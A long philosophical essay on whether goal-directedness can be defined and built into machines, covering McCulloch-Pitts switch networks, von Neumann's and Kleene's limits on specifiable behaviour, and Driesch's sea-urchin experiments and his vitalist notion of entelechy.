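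### Differences of degree and the eye of the beholder

There may be no sharp line between systems that are goal-directed and systems that are not. Tugby asks why we should not accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, only to a lower degree than a homing missile. The ball returns after only a narrow range of disturbances, and it will not return once someone takes it out of the bowl. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock have developed similar views.

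But recovering from a wider range of disturbances does not seem to make something more goal-directed. A boulder at the bottom of a broad valley can roll back from much further away than a marble in a teacup, yet it is no closer to having a goal. Any measure of goal-directedness will have to be based on something else.

Faulty systems raise a further difficulty, which Bedau mentions. If every steady return to a state shows a goal, we would assign the wrong goal to a faulty system. Suppose a thermostat develops a fault and keeps a room at 30 degrees when its dial is set to 20. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 30 degrees, so 30 degrees would be its goal and we could not call it faulty for keeping the room at that temperature.

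One could instead say that the difference lies in the observer, and that the blood has a goal and the marble does not because people take an interest in the state of their blood. Bedau has three objections:

- There would be no goal-directed systems if there were no people.
- Some living things may remain undiscovered forever, and they have goals in which nobody takes an interest.
- Caring about whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give it a goal.

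Okasha suggests a version that is harder to dismiss. The things theorists class as goal-directed may share only the psychological reaction they provoke in people, who see them as the work of something consciously aiming at a result. He points to studies in which people, from a young age, see purposes where there are none. This reaction is different from caring about the outcome, so Bedau's objection about caring doesn't apply. An undiscovered organism could also count as goal-directed if it would provoke the reaction in someone who saw it. The drawback is that "goal-directed" would then describe people's habits of thought as much as the organism. Okasha sees one promising way to avoid this, which is to show that all goal-directed processes depend on an inner representation of the end state. That requirement would exclude the marble, but it might also exclude the amoeba, which may have no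 such representation.

### Why "what it would do" is not a definition

The cat at the mousehole showed how hard it is to define a goal by what a system would do in other circumstances. Tugby argues that such definitions fail in the same ways as earlier definitions of dispositions, which are properties such as being fragile or soluble. A simple definition of "fragile" is "would break if struck". Philosophers have found three kinds of counterexample to definitions like this, and Tugby matches each with a case about goals.

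| What goes wrong | Disposition | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The test removes the property | A wire is live, but a device cuts the power the instant a conductor touches it | A cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would distract it with salmon the moment one appeared |
| Something outside prevents the result | A uranium pile is disposed to a chain reaction, but boron rods absorb the radiation | A bird of prey is trying to kill, but unusual shadows cast by its prey disorient it |
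| The result occurs without the property | A foam dish is not fragile, but striking it makes a noise that would provoke someone into tearing it apart | A bird of prey behaves as if its goal were to wound, because it always wounds its prey without killing it |

The philosopher David Lewis repaired the definition of dispositions by requiring the object to keep the inner property underlying the disposition for long enough. This handles the wire case, and perhaps the salmon, but not the uranium, because the rods do not change its inner properties. A later proposal requires only that the result occur in a suitable proportion of cases. Applied to goals, it would allow for an odd coincidence such as the salmon. But the cat would go for a bowl of cream on almost any occasion, so the proposal would still wrongly count the cream as its goal while it waits for a mouse.

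Tugby suggests that being directed at a goal is a power of the system. A power can exist without ever producing its result, so a cat that never catches a mouse can still be directed at catching one. But Tugby notes that if a power needs only a little plasticity and persistence to count as goal-directed, then most or even all powers might qualify. The marble might then count as goal-directed again. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, makes a related objection to theories that treat powers as inherently teleological. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but it does not repel them for the sake of anything, and it has no better or worse way of doing so.

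### Getting it wrong

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that what goal-directed activities have in common is that they can go right or wrong. One of their main examples is blood clotting. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, detect an injury only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that the injury exposes. If they meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery, they may start a clot where there is no injury and block the artery. A clot can also form too late or be too small.

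A marble can't go wrong in this way. If a crumb stops it halfway down the bowl, it rests where the forces on it balance, just as it would at the bottom. In *Biological mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2026) say the same of electrons, and remark that the only mistakes in physics are made by physicists. They distinguish mistakes from failures that merely happen to an organism. The dinosaurs made no mistake when, on the popular account, a meteorite wiped them out. A hen that tries to hatch a golf ball does make a mistake. Even a healthy hen can do this, because hens can't reliably tell golf balls from eggs.

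The possibility of error helps with a problem that the philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised for Nagel in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells. If a system's goal is whatever state it works towards, Nagel has to say that the immune system's goal is to destroy those cells. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infectious agents. The attack is misdirected because the molecules that reveal an infection are indistinguishable from some on the body's own cells.

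Their reply is plausible, but it assumes that something other than the system's actual behaviour determines its goal. For Oderberg and colleagues, an organism functions properly when it acts effectively in its environment, which means at least surviving, staying healthy and reproducing. This is close to what Bedau means by the organism's good. The test of error is therefore not independent of Bedau's condition, and anyone who doubts that nature contains standards of proper functioning will also doubt that platelets make mistakes.

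*What is life?* (Oderberg, 2025) argues that physics and chemistry cannot supply the standard for judging an animal's movements. Oderberg imagines a demon who knows every physical and chemical fact about an animal. The animal looks for its prey in the wrong place, wanders about, then finds the prey and eats it. Oderberg says that nothing in the physical facts marks the first search as a mistake. This slightly overstates the case, because the demon could work out which movements, if repeated, would keep the animal alive and which would starve it. But those calculations would not explain why staying alive is the standard, and a mechanistic explanation of goals still has to account for that.

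The test of error separates the torpedo from the marble, since a torpedo that chases a whale has made a mistake. But according to Oderberg and colleagues, artefacts make mistakes only by reference to the living things that make or use them, so the whale is the wrong target only by the navy's standards. Tugby points out that on theories like Nagel's, a system that came about by accident could be goal-directed. Suppose a simple torpedo came together by accident and steered towards any loud noise. It would correct its course towards whales and ships alike, and if Oderberg and colleagues are right, it would not be making a mistake in either case.

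## A network of simple switches: whether purpose can be described exactly and therefore built

Between 1943 and the early 1950s, a few mathematicians and scientists developed a general reply to people who deny that a torpedo has a purpose of its own. These people usually think that the torpedo lacks something. If they can say exactly what it lacks, an engineer can use their statement as a specification to build a machine that has it. If they can't, it is unclear what they are denying. The reply relies on a result about networks of very simple switches.

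### The switches

The networks come from a neurophysiologist and a logician, McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They treated a nerve cell as a switch, or unit, that at each moment either fires or stays quiet, according to these rules:

- A unit has a threshold, which is the number of excitatory inputs that must be active at once to make it fire.
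- It may also have inhibitory inputs, and a single active one keeps it from firing.
- It fires one moment after its inputs meet these conditions, and this delay is the same for every unit.
- The connections between units never change.

A unit with two excitatory inputs fires when either is active if its threshold is 1, and only when both are active if its threshold is 2. An inhibitory input adds a "not". Each unit therefore fires when a simple statement about the previous moment, such as "A and not B", is true, and a network can combine such statements into longer ones.

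McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nerve cells are more complicated than simple switches and that learning makes lasting changes in a nervous system. They showed that fixed networks could match the behaviour of changing ones, but they denied that this equivalence was a "factual explanation" of learning.

### A small light-seeker

Four units are enough to make a wheeled machine behave as if it were looking for a lamp. The machine has a light sensor on each side and rolls straight ahead unless a unit makes it turn. Each unit has a threshold of 1.

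| Unit | Excitatory inputs | Inhibitory inputs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left sensor | Right sensor | Turns the machine left |
| Right | Right sensor | Left sensor | Turns the machine right |
| Memory | Both sensors and the memory unit itself | None | Excites the search unit |
| Search | Memory unit | Both sensors | Makes the machine circle |

Suppose the lamp is to the machine's left. The machine turns to face it, and then someone switches the lamp off.

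| Moment | Light falls on | Units that fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left sensor | None |
| 2 | Left sensor | Left, memory |
| 3 | Both sensors | Left, memory |
| 4 | Neither | Memory |
| 5 | Neither | Memory, search |

At moment 3 the machine faces the lamp but is still turning, because the left unit responds to where the light was a moment earlier. Delays like this are one reason steering overshoots.

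The memory unit is one of its own inputs, so once it has fired it keeps itself firing. It records only that there was light at some time, not when or where. This is enough to keep the machine circling after the lamp has gone out, whereas the simple torpedo had nothing to steer by when it had no target.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a system exhibits "purposive behavior" if it responds to the difference between its inputs and some activity inside a self-exciting network in a way that reduces that difference. The search unit roughly fits this definition, since it fires when the memory unit is active and the sensors are not, and the circling it causes tends to bring any light back into view. Rosenblueth and colleagues had located the goal outside the machine, in the object whose signals guide it, whereas McCulloch and Pitts put a stand-in for the goal inside. In the light-seeker, that stand-in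 is only a single unit that is either on or off.

### From a description to a network

There is a routine procedure for building a network from a description that covers a fixed stretch of time. Suppose an engineer wants a unit that fires after certain patterns of light over the last three moments. With two sensors and three moments, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible patterns. For each pattern that should trigger the unit, the engineer adds another unit, with an excitatory connection for every "light" and an inhibitory one for every "dark". Chains of delaying units hold back the earlier signals so that all the signals arrive together. The final unit fires if any of the pattern units does. The mathematician Stephen Kleene described this construction and proved that it works in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a memorandum on his 1951 research. A pattern of complete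 darkness also needs a unit that is already firing at the start, because inhibition alone can't make anything fire.

McCulloch and Pitts applied the method to an illusion. If something cold touches the skin for only a moment, people feel heat, but if it stays longer they feel cold. McCulloch and Pitts wrote down when a "heat" unit and a "cold" unit should fire, given the recent activity of heat and cold receptors in the skin. From these conditions they derived a small network that behaves accordingly, without needing any further insight into illusions.

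In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a September 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann concluded from such results that a suitable finite network can do "anything that can be completely and unambiguously put into words". He was answering the common claim that the nervous system does things no ordinary mechanism could do, for which some people had named particular functions as examples. In his view, a difficulty of principle could arise only where people were unable to describe the behaviour completely.

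The physicist Donald MacKay turned this into an argument about minds. He preferred the word "artefact" to "machine" because people tended to assume that a machine, by definition, could have no purposes of its own. *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, an abstract of a talk he gave in 1950, proposes a mechanism that might in principle match "all describable forms of human behaviour". *From Mechanism to Mind* (MacKay, 1953) argues that specifying a behavioural test exactly amounts in principle to specifying a mechanism that can pass it, so engineers can remedy any shortcoming in an artefact's behaviour as soon as someone specifies it.

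Critics might say that the light-seeker has no purpose because it would circle in a dark room until its battery ran flat. But an engineer can make it stop searching after a while by running a chain of delaying units from the search unit to an inhibitory input on the memory unit. If the critics object that it can't choose between two lamps, or break off to recharge, the engineer can add those abilities too. MacKay thought that an artefact could even form and change its own purposes in response to experience.

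A specification can also be exact and still be wrong, as Kleene illustrated with a story about robots built for an imaginary navy. Each robot was to abandon ship if it had smelled no rat for three hours and land then came into sight. The navy installed the robots in harbour, and they all went overboard three moments after someone connected the batteries. Every unit in their networks was inactive when the power came on, the same state as if the robots had smelled no rat for three hours. The customers could describe the fault as soon as they saw it, and Kleene gave ways of correcting it. This fits MacKay's argument, which requires only that people can specify faults one by one.

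### Whether a mind can be specified

Some critics would refuse to supply a specification. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. He debated this with the mathematician Alan Turing in Manchester in October 1949. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the notes of that discussion, Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet, and that it would be impossible to find out the program of even quite a simple machine by examining it. Psychologists' failure to write down the rules of the mind is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

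*Michael Polanyi* (Blum, 2010) sets out another of Polanyi's arguments, along with the documents of the debate. Polanyi argued that a formal system works as reasoning only because a person identifies its symbols, knows what they mean and accepts its proofs, and that the system itself doesn't contain these acts. People do perform them when they use a calculating machine. But his conclusion that no mechanism could perform them needs a further premise, since a person's grasp of the symbols might itself depend on a mechanism.

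When someone at the same meeting asked whether one could "put a purpose into a machine", Turing said that trial and error could do it, and defined purpose as "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". This is the kind of specification that MacKay's argument requires. It is also easy to meet, so many people will doubt that it captures what they meant by purpose.

After von Neumann's lecture, the biologist Paul Weiss raised a different objection, that purposeful creatures cope with situations nobody could have listed in advance. He pointed out that animals still behave usefully after experimenters have damaged their nervous systems in countless ways. Von Neumann answered that a designer has to foresee only the general character of disturbances. Armour plate of a certain strength will stop any shell below that strength, however novel the gun. The light-seeker likewise turns towards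 a lamp no matter what has moved it. His answer works when the unforeseen cases have something in common that the designer can name.

If von Neumann was right, nobody can argue that a purposeful behaviour must come from a soul on the grounds that no mechanism could produce it, provided the behaviour can be described exactly. This doesn't show that people have no souls. A network might be able to produce a woman's walk to the kitchen without resembling whatever actually produces it in her. Kleene was similarly modest about the model, saying that the real process "could be this way".

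### Descriptions that no network can satisfy

Taken literally, von Neumann's claim is false. Kleene proved that finite networks can recognise only what he called regular patterns. These can be built from patterns of fixed length by allowing alternatives, putting one pattern after another, and repeating a pattern any number of times.

Matched brackets are a simple exception. A row of opening brackets followed by closing brackets is matched if there are equally many of each. That description is complete and unambiguous, and it covers rows of every length. But a network of *n* units has at most 2ⁿ combined states. If someone feeds it more opening brackets than it has states, two different numbers of brackets must leave it in the same state. It will then respond identically to both, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. Kleene's own example was a signal that arrives at moments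 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers. The gaps keep growing, so any network eventually has too few states to tell when the next signal is due.

More memory solves both problems. A Turing machine, the idealised computer that Turing described in 1936, has a finite set of states but can also read and write on an unlimited tape, where it can keep a tally of the brackets. McCulloch and Pitts had remarked that their networks could compute everything a Turing machine can if they had such a tape, and less without it.

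Some tasks can be described exactly even though no Turing machine can perform them. One is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program called Checker always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program, uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it stops if Checker outputs "runs forever" and runs forever if Checker outputs "stops". Checker is wrong in both cases, so no program can solve the halting problem.

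According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Turing held that his machines can do anything one could call "purely mechanical". Copeland warns in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that Turing never claimed his machines could do whatever any possible machine can. The proof that no ordinary computer, however large, can solve the halting problem therefore leaves open whether some other physical device could.

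Neither limit shows that purpose is beyond machines. The limit on brackets concerns rows of unlimited length, which nobody has to deal with. Kleene estimated that a human life of a hundred years contains a few trillion moments when a nerve cell can fire. Ten units have 1,024 combined states, enough to count a thousand open brackets if further units do the updating, and most people would lose count well before that. The woman who fetches a glass of water does not have to solve any problem of this kind.

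The halting problem would matter if people could solve it and had to do so to act with a purpose, but no one has shown either. People can also have a purpose they can't achieve, as astronomers did when they searched for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. A machine that checks whether programs stop will sometimes fail to find out, but that doesn't show that it had no purpose.

Still, the results require a correction to von Neumann's claim. The description has to give a rule, which a computer with limited memory could follow, that determines what the thing does in response to the inputs it has received so far. Describing only the result is not enough, because the halting problem can be described that way and no computer can solve it. Most of the abilities that critics say the light-seeker lacks, such as giving up or choosing between lamps, can be described by such a rule.

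### When the description is as complicated as the thing

Von Neumann doubted that a general ability such as seeing likeness could be described briefly, and more memory would not remove this doubt. It is easy to describe how a network could recognise a triangle with straight sides. One can then add triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or with only some shading to suggest them, but the boundary of the list becomes less definite as it grows. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of seeing that one thing looks like another. He thought no one would try to define this general ability in any practical amount of space, and that the simplest description of it might be a diagram of the connections in the visual brain.

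The physiologist Ralph Gerard asked von Neumann after the lecture, "Is there any catch in this?" Von Neumann said that the real difficulty was to describe the brain's functions in few enough words to read in a lifetime. Even if someone managed it in ten or twenty years, the network built from the description might be far larger than a brain, perhaps too large for the physical universe. A network built from lists of patterns can grow this way quickly, since two sensors over twenty moments already allow more than a trillion possible patterns. He wondered whether such a network would leave the true problem unsolved, which is how a brain of ordinary size does everything it does. In the same lecture, he called for a new kind of logic to deal with such complexity and described automata that build copies of themselves.

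Purpose may be an ability of this sort. Attempts to define the cat's goal by what it would do needed an endless list of obstacles and distractions, much as the definition of a triangle needed an endless list of variants. A person who wants water will go round a chair but usually not through a neighbour's window, and will forget the water if the house catches fire. If no summary of such judgements is shorter than a description of the brain that makes them, a critic may be right that the light-seeker lacks something and still be unable to say what it is. It would then be unfair to demand that the critic specify the missing thing or withdraw the objection.

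But purpose could still be mechanical. In von Neumann's example, the description that can't be shortened is the wiring of a physical brain. Someone could also still build the ability by copying the mechanism, even if they couldn't summarise what it does. MacKay also sketched a machine that would learn what nobody had written down. It would print English words, at first more or less at random, and change the probability of each word according to which sequences made sense. If necessary, it would draw its own corrections from a large supply of English text.

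Vagueness about where purpose begins is no obstacle to building it either. In the discussion of MacKay's paper, Gordon Barnes imagined a series of machines running from a humanlike artefact down to a thermostat and a cork bobbing on water, and asked where in the series mental concepts begin to apply. MacKay replied that people can tell a beard from a bare chin without knowing at which hair a beard begins. A maker of theatrical beards can also make one without knowing this.

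### What a behavioural specification leaves out

A machine that meets a specification of purposeful behaviour may still have no purpose, because the specification may leave out what makes such behaviour purposeful. The philosopher Wolfe Mays made a similar point about thinking in *Can Machines Think?*, a reply to Turing. A man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin in the newspaper may name the same horse as someone who has studied the form, but he has not exercised judgement. Mays concluded that how a machine does something matters, not just what it does.

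Part of this complaint is easy to answer. MacKay's argument covered tests of an artefact's internal activity as well as its outward behaviour, so a critic can specify how the machine must reach its results. Critics have good reason to do so, because McCulloch and Pitts had shown that many different networks can produce the same behaviour. If a purposive act requires a belief and a desire that jointly cause it, as Ducasse held, and if these are kinds of neural mechanism, as he allowed they might be, then the specification should include them.

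Mays also had private experience in mind, and here MacKay claimed much less. He was prepared to argue that an artefact could pass any test for consciousness that people can put into words, but he did not think this would prove it conscious. He called the step from behaving in every way as if conscious to being conscious "deductively unbridgeable". He added that people face the same gap with one another, so anyone who proposes a strict test for artefacts risks failing it themselves. His verdict on whether an artificial personality could ever be fully human was "Not proven". He suspected that any barrier would be people's limited understanding of themselves rather than engineering.

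Some things can be described exactly but not built from the description. A forger with good enough equipment can reproduce every mark and fibre of a banknote, but the copy is still a forgery, because a genuine note is one that the bank issued. That condition is easy to state, but no improvement to the paper or ink will meet it. Purpose could also depend on a thing's origin. If a purpose belongs to a thing only when no maker put it there, an engineer cannot give a machine its own purpose by installing one.

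Martyn Cundy came close to this objection in a written comment on MacKay's paper. He wrote that any purpose a machine displays comes from the person who made it and determined its laws of behaviour. One might as well, he argued, record everything a person does in a lifetime and have a machine play it back. MacKay answered that a recording would be useless in conversation, since it would give old replies to new questions. But a machine that answers new questions still has a maker, so this doesn't answer Cundy's point about where its purpose comes from. Cundy's rule would also need defending, since parents and teachers give children many of their purposes. But if he is right that origins matter, a critic can say exactly what the light-seeker lacks without showing an engineer how to build it.

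## A divided sea-urchin embryo: whether a non-mechanical source explains purpose or postpones the explanation

Cundy's objection that a machine's purposes come from whoever made it does not apply to an embryo, because nobody assembles one. An embryo still develops towards a definite form, and sometimes reaches it even after severe damage. In the 1890s the German embryologist Hans Driesch found out how much damage an embryo could recover from. He eventually concluded that no machine could do what an embryo does, and that a non-material factor must direct its development.

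### Half an embryo and a whole larva

In 1888 Wilhelm Roux, another German embryologist, let a frog's egg divide into two cells, then killed one of them with a hot needle. The other cell developed into half an embryo. This fitted a theory Roux shared with the biologist August Weismann. They thought that the nucleus of an egg contains a complicated structure, and that cell division gives different parts of it to different cells, so each cell ends up with only what its descendants need.

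Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins in 1891. He shook two-celled embryos hard enough to separate the cells, or to kill one and spare the other. At first the results matched Roux's. A lone cell divided as if its partner were still there, and by evening it had become an open half-sphere of about two hundred cells. Then the rim began to bend inwards, and the next morning a complete hollow ball was swimming in the dish. Driesch still expected it to form half a gut, but it became a small, normally shaped whole larva.

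Roux replied that the cells must contain reserve hereditary material for emergencies. *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (Bolduc, 2023) reports that Driesch compared Roux's theory to a pyramid standing on its point, with auxiliary hypotheses piled on top. When Driesch pressed eggs between glass plates, the cells formed a flat sheet and had different neighbours than usual, but these eggs also became normal larvae.

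Driesch did not give up on mechanism at once. Churchill's *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* describes the "machine theory" he published in 1894, in which every nucleus keeps all the hereditary material and the substance around it determines which signals reach it. The nucleus responds by releasing chemicals that change what the cell will respond to next. But Driesch relied on the embryo's two poles as reference points for its cells. In 1895 he cut older embryos in half between the poles, and each half formed a complete gut with the usual proportions despite having lost one pole. According to Bolduc, Driesch could no longer see where in the embryo the causes of such a recovery might be. He had become a vitalist by 1899.

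### Why Driesch thought no machine could do it

Driesch did not argue that development must be non-mechanical simply because it is purposeful. He criticised other vitalists for doing so, since a machine might produce purposeful results too. His argument was that these particular results rule machines out. By "machine" he meant any definite arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a definite effect. The argument runs roughly as follows:

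1. A larva has different parts in different places, so a machine that builds one must also have different parts in different places.
2. Almost any large enough piece of an early embryo can form a whole larva, so each such piece would have to contain the whole machine.
3. These pieces overlap. A cell that would form gut in one piece might form skin in another, so every cell would have to serve as every part of the machine.
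4. The machine would then be the same in all its parts, which contradicts step 1.
5. So no machine builds the larva, and something else must.

Driesch also put this as a formula, in which what a cell becomes depends on its position, the size of the piece it belongs to, and a further factor, E. He called E "entelechy", Aristotle's word, because E contains its end within itself. Driesch (1908), in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, denied that entelechy is a force or a form of energy, or that it has a location. He thought it acts by holding back chemical reactions that could otherwise occur and then releasing them as development requires.

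Step 5 is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of eliminated explanations is. In 1932 the philosopher and physicist Philipp Frank objected that Driesch had not considered every possible mechanism and had not shown that none would ever be found (Chen 2019, *Revisiting the Logical Empiricist Criticisms of Vitalism*). A stronger objection is that step 1 is false, because parts with identical construction can do different things when they are in different positions.

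### A row of identical cells

In 1969 the biologist Lewis Wolpert reduced Driesch's problem to a puzzle. A row of cells has to form a French flag, with equal bands of blue, white and red, no matter how many cells there are or which ones are removed.

One solution gives each cell two numbers. The cell at the left end, which has no neighbour on its left, takes 1 as its left number, and every other cell takes one more than its left neighbour's. The right numbers work the same way from the other end. A cell turns blue if twice its left number is less than its right number, red if twice its right number is less than its left number, and white otherwise. This is the result for a row of six:

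| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Right number | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour | Blue | Blue | White | White | Red | Red |

A row of twelve forms bands of four. If someone cuts it in two, the cells at the cut lose a neighbour, the numbers change, and each half forms a smaller flag with bands of two. The sixth cell of the original row, which was white, turns red if it is now the right-hand end of a piece and blue if it is the left-hand end. So every cell can serve as any part of the flag, which Driesch thought impossible for a machine. This is possible because all the cells follow the same rule, which does not itself have the shape of a flag.

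The cells do need to distinguish left from right. Driesch had already accepted this when he supposed that the egg's substance has a built-in direction, as a magnet does. He had also considered signals from two ends, but rejected them because he expected each end to produce its structures at their normal size, so that a small piece would have two full-sized ends and no middle. This would happen if the two signals acted independently, but in the row each cell compares them, which keeps the bands in proportion.

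### What the cells of an embryo do

The cells of a real embryo respond to signals that vary with position, though the embryo does no counting. In the 1920s Hilde Mangold, working with the embryologist Hans Spemann, moved a small piece of one newt embryo into another, and the tissue around it formed a second embryo. Spemann concluded that the piece was organising its surroundings. Biologists later identified some of the molecules involved in such processes. Bolduc's example is the *bicoid* gene in fruit flies. Its protein is most concentrated at the front of the embryo and scarcer towards the back, and other genes switch on or off depending on how much is present.

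A lone sea-urchin cell can form a whole larva because it has a complete set of genes and, since the first division runs from pole to pole, some material from both ends of the egg. Signals between its descendants then affect which genes are active in each. For example, a protein called Nodal marks the side where the mouth will form. It increases its own production and that of an inhibitor, which spreads further and keeps Nodal production from increasing in other regions. An isolated half can use this loop to establish a new mouth side. Driesch's 1894 theory, which proposed a full set of hereditary material in every nucleus and signals between cells, was closer to this account than the vitalism that replaced it.

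The same facts help explain why division often fails to produce whole larvae. If someone cuts a sea-urchin embryo across the middle at the hollow-ball stage, the upper half usually develops no further, because it lacks the lower half's material and signals. In comb jellies and many molluscs, separated cells form incomplete larvae even at the two-cell stage, because different regions of the egg already contain different materials. Frogs fall in between. When the biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan repeated Roux's experiment on frog eggs, he found that the surviving cell could form a whole embryo if he turned the egg over, which let its contents rearrange.

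Driesch knew about these failures, and he suggested that some eggs might be too stiff to reorganise. But if the egg's physical state determines whether an embryo recovers, it is less clear what entelechy adds. The zoologist Charles Child objected that Driesch had exaggerated the successes. Child said that isolated parts are never exactly equivalent, and that small embryos keep the normal proportions only approximately.

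### Machines that copy and repair themselves

Driesch's second argument was about heredity. An animal's eggs all descend from a single cell through a long series of divisions, and he thought it absurd that a complicated machine could be divided hundreds of times and remain whole each time. He replied to the suggestion that something builds the machine afresh in every egg by saying that this is not much help if the builder is another machine. He was in effect raising his own postponement objection against mechanism.

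Von Neumann's lecture of 1948 contains an answer to it. He described an automaton with three working parts and a set of coded instructions:

- A constructor builds whatever the instructions describe.
- A copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them.
- A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new instructions into the new machine.

If the instructions describe the constructor, the copier and the controller, the automaton builds a complete copy of itself, which can do the same. The automaton uses the instructions twice, once as orders and once as something to copy, so they don't have to include a description of themselves, which would need to include another description, and so on forever. Cells do much the same with DNA, using its genes to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

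This answers the argument about heredity but not the one about division, because von Neumann's automaton would stop working if cut in half. Neural cellular automata come closer to what an embryo does. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), by Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues, describes a grid of simulated cells, each of which stores sixteen numbers. Every cell uses the same small neural network to repeatedly update its numbers, based on its own state and the states of its immediate neighbours. The researchers trained the network until a single starting cell would grow into a chosen picture, such as a lizard. When they also damaged the pictures during training, the grown lizards could replace large missing parts. No central controller directs the repair, and each cell receives information about its position in the picture only through its neighbours.

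The computer running the simulation would not survive being cut in half, but the rule needs only local information, so engineers could give each cell its own chip. A more important difference is that the damaged lizards regrow to their original size, whereas Driesch's separated cells formed small but complete larvae. In this respect the automaton is more like a newt regrowing a leg, and the row of numbered cells is a better model of the sea urchin. Neither model shows how embryos actually work, but one working design is enough to refute Driesch's claim that no possible machine could do such things.

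### The postponement objection

Driesch's argument fails, but entelechy could still be real. Perhaps it directs embryos even though machines could direct them too. The postponement objection is therefore about what entelechy would explain if it did exist.

Even if entelechy arranges the cells, that doesn't explain why it arranges them into a sea-urchin larva rather than a starfish or a shapeless lump. If it aims at that form, its aiming needs an explanation as much as the embryo's development did. Without such an aim, how it gets the cells into the right places still needs an explanation.

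Driesch held, with qualifications, that entelechy aims at a form. He denied that it is a mind but said it must have something comparable to knowing and willing, directed at a specific result it has never experienced. He admitted that people are "by no means able to understand" this and regarded it as vitalism's greatest difficulty.

Explaining one purpose by another can be informative. This works when a historian explains a company's strategy by what its employees wanted, because their individual aims were simpler than the strategy. But entelechy is no simpler than the larva, since Driesch held that every change entelechy makes in the embryo corresponds to some feature it already has. Bolduc traces this view to Driesch's principle that the diversity in a natural system can never increase by itself. If that were true, all the larva's organisation would have to exist beforehand in some other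 form, and Hume's Philo could ask what explains it there. The row of cells is a counterexample to the principle, at least as applied to visible patterns, because it starts out uniform except at its ends and produces three bands.

Driesch argued that a machine could not be divided and stay whole, but his own experiment raises a further problem for entelechy, because the shaking can leave two larvae that each need direction. Either one entelechy now governs both or a second has appeared. Driesch answered that the concept of division doesn't apply to entelechy, since it is not in space. This exempts entelechy from the problem but doesn't explain how both larvae get their direction. UNSW Embryology's *Embryology History* reproduces Driesch's 1892 drawings of incompletely divided embryos that became conjoined twins, and his theory provides no way to find out how many entelechies such a pair has.

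### Carnap's complaint

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap criticised entelechy for a different reason. When the two men debated, Driesch defended entelechy by pointing out that physicists had introduced magnetism to explain what they saw. According to Chen, Carnap replied that physicists had also given laws of magnetism. For example, one end of a magnetised needle that swings freely will point north. Driesch had no comparable law. Frank suggested that one might be a rule for how much of a dividing egg can be removed and still leave a whole organism to grow.

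These critics object that entelechy leads to no new predictions. Chen stresses that they did not reject it for being non-material. They accepted magnetic fields and atoms, which nobody can see either, because these came with laws that had testable consequences. The postponement objection is instead that entelechy already contains the purposefulness it is meant to explain.

A theory can have either fault without the other. If Driesch had found Frank's rule, and it had held for species that nobody had yet tested, Carnap would have had no complaint. But if the rule depended on entelechy knowing what a larva needs, how entelechy knew this would still be unexplained. In Molière's play, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. His theory predicts nothing new, but it doesn't assume that opium has purposes.

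Driesch's best defence against Carnap is that he meant entelechy to be lawful. He wrote that, given certain circumstances and a certain entelechy in a certain state, only one event can follow. But here he claims only that there are laws, without stating one. Even with such a law, an embryologist would need to know the entelechy's state to apply it, and the only evidence of that state is the development the entelechy is supposed to explain.

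Carnap's complaint applies to entelechy but not to everything Driesch did. Bolduc shows that Child, Spemann and Wolpert all took up Driesch's description of the problem, which guided research for decades after biologists had rejected his solution.

### Where an explanation may stop

Vitalists can also reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere. The physicist Ernst Mach, whom Chen quotes, similarly thought that the mechanical phenomena on which people base their explanations are no easier to understand than what they explain. Driesch compared entelechy with physical constants such as specific heat, and conceded that all explanation involves a good deal of circularity.

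An explanation that stops at something unexplained is not necessarily at fault. Newton did not know what causes gravity, but his law was still a great discovery because it covers tides and comets as well as falling apples, and because people can use it to calculate how strongly two bodies will attract each other before watching them move. A legitimate stopping point explains more than the facts that led people to propose it, and can be checked independently of them. Driesch did apply entelechy widely, to healing, instinct and human action. But he inferred it separately in each case from the supposed failure of mechanical explanation, so no one could use one case to predict the next.

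Newton's law of gravity explains the tides but not why there is gravity. Similarly, a version of entelechy with well-tested laws might explain the shapes of larvae and leave purpose as a basic feature of the world. This view would be coherent, and the postponement objection would not refute it, but its supporters could no longer say that entelechy explains purpose.

### Agents as basic causes

Roderick Chisholm took this position about people in a 1964 lecture, *Human Freedom and the Self*, and so did Richard Taylor in *Action and Purpose* (1966), sixteen years after he criticized Rosenblueth and colleagues. Causation is usually understood as one event causing another, as when the woman's thirst causes her to get up. Chisholm and Taylor held that the woman herself can cause something to happen, and that her causing it does not consist in an event inside her causing it. Philosophers call this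 agent causation, and it does not require the agent to be a soul.

Chisholm's reason concerned responsibility. He thought that if earlier events made the woman act, she could not have done otherwise, and that if nothing caused the act, it was an accident and not something she did. He concluded that she must have caused it without anything else causing her to do so.

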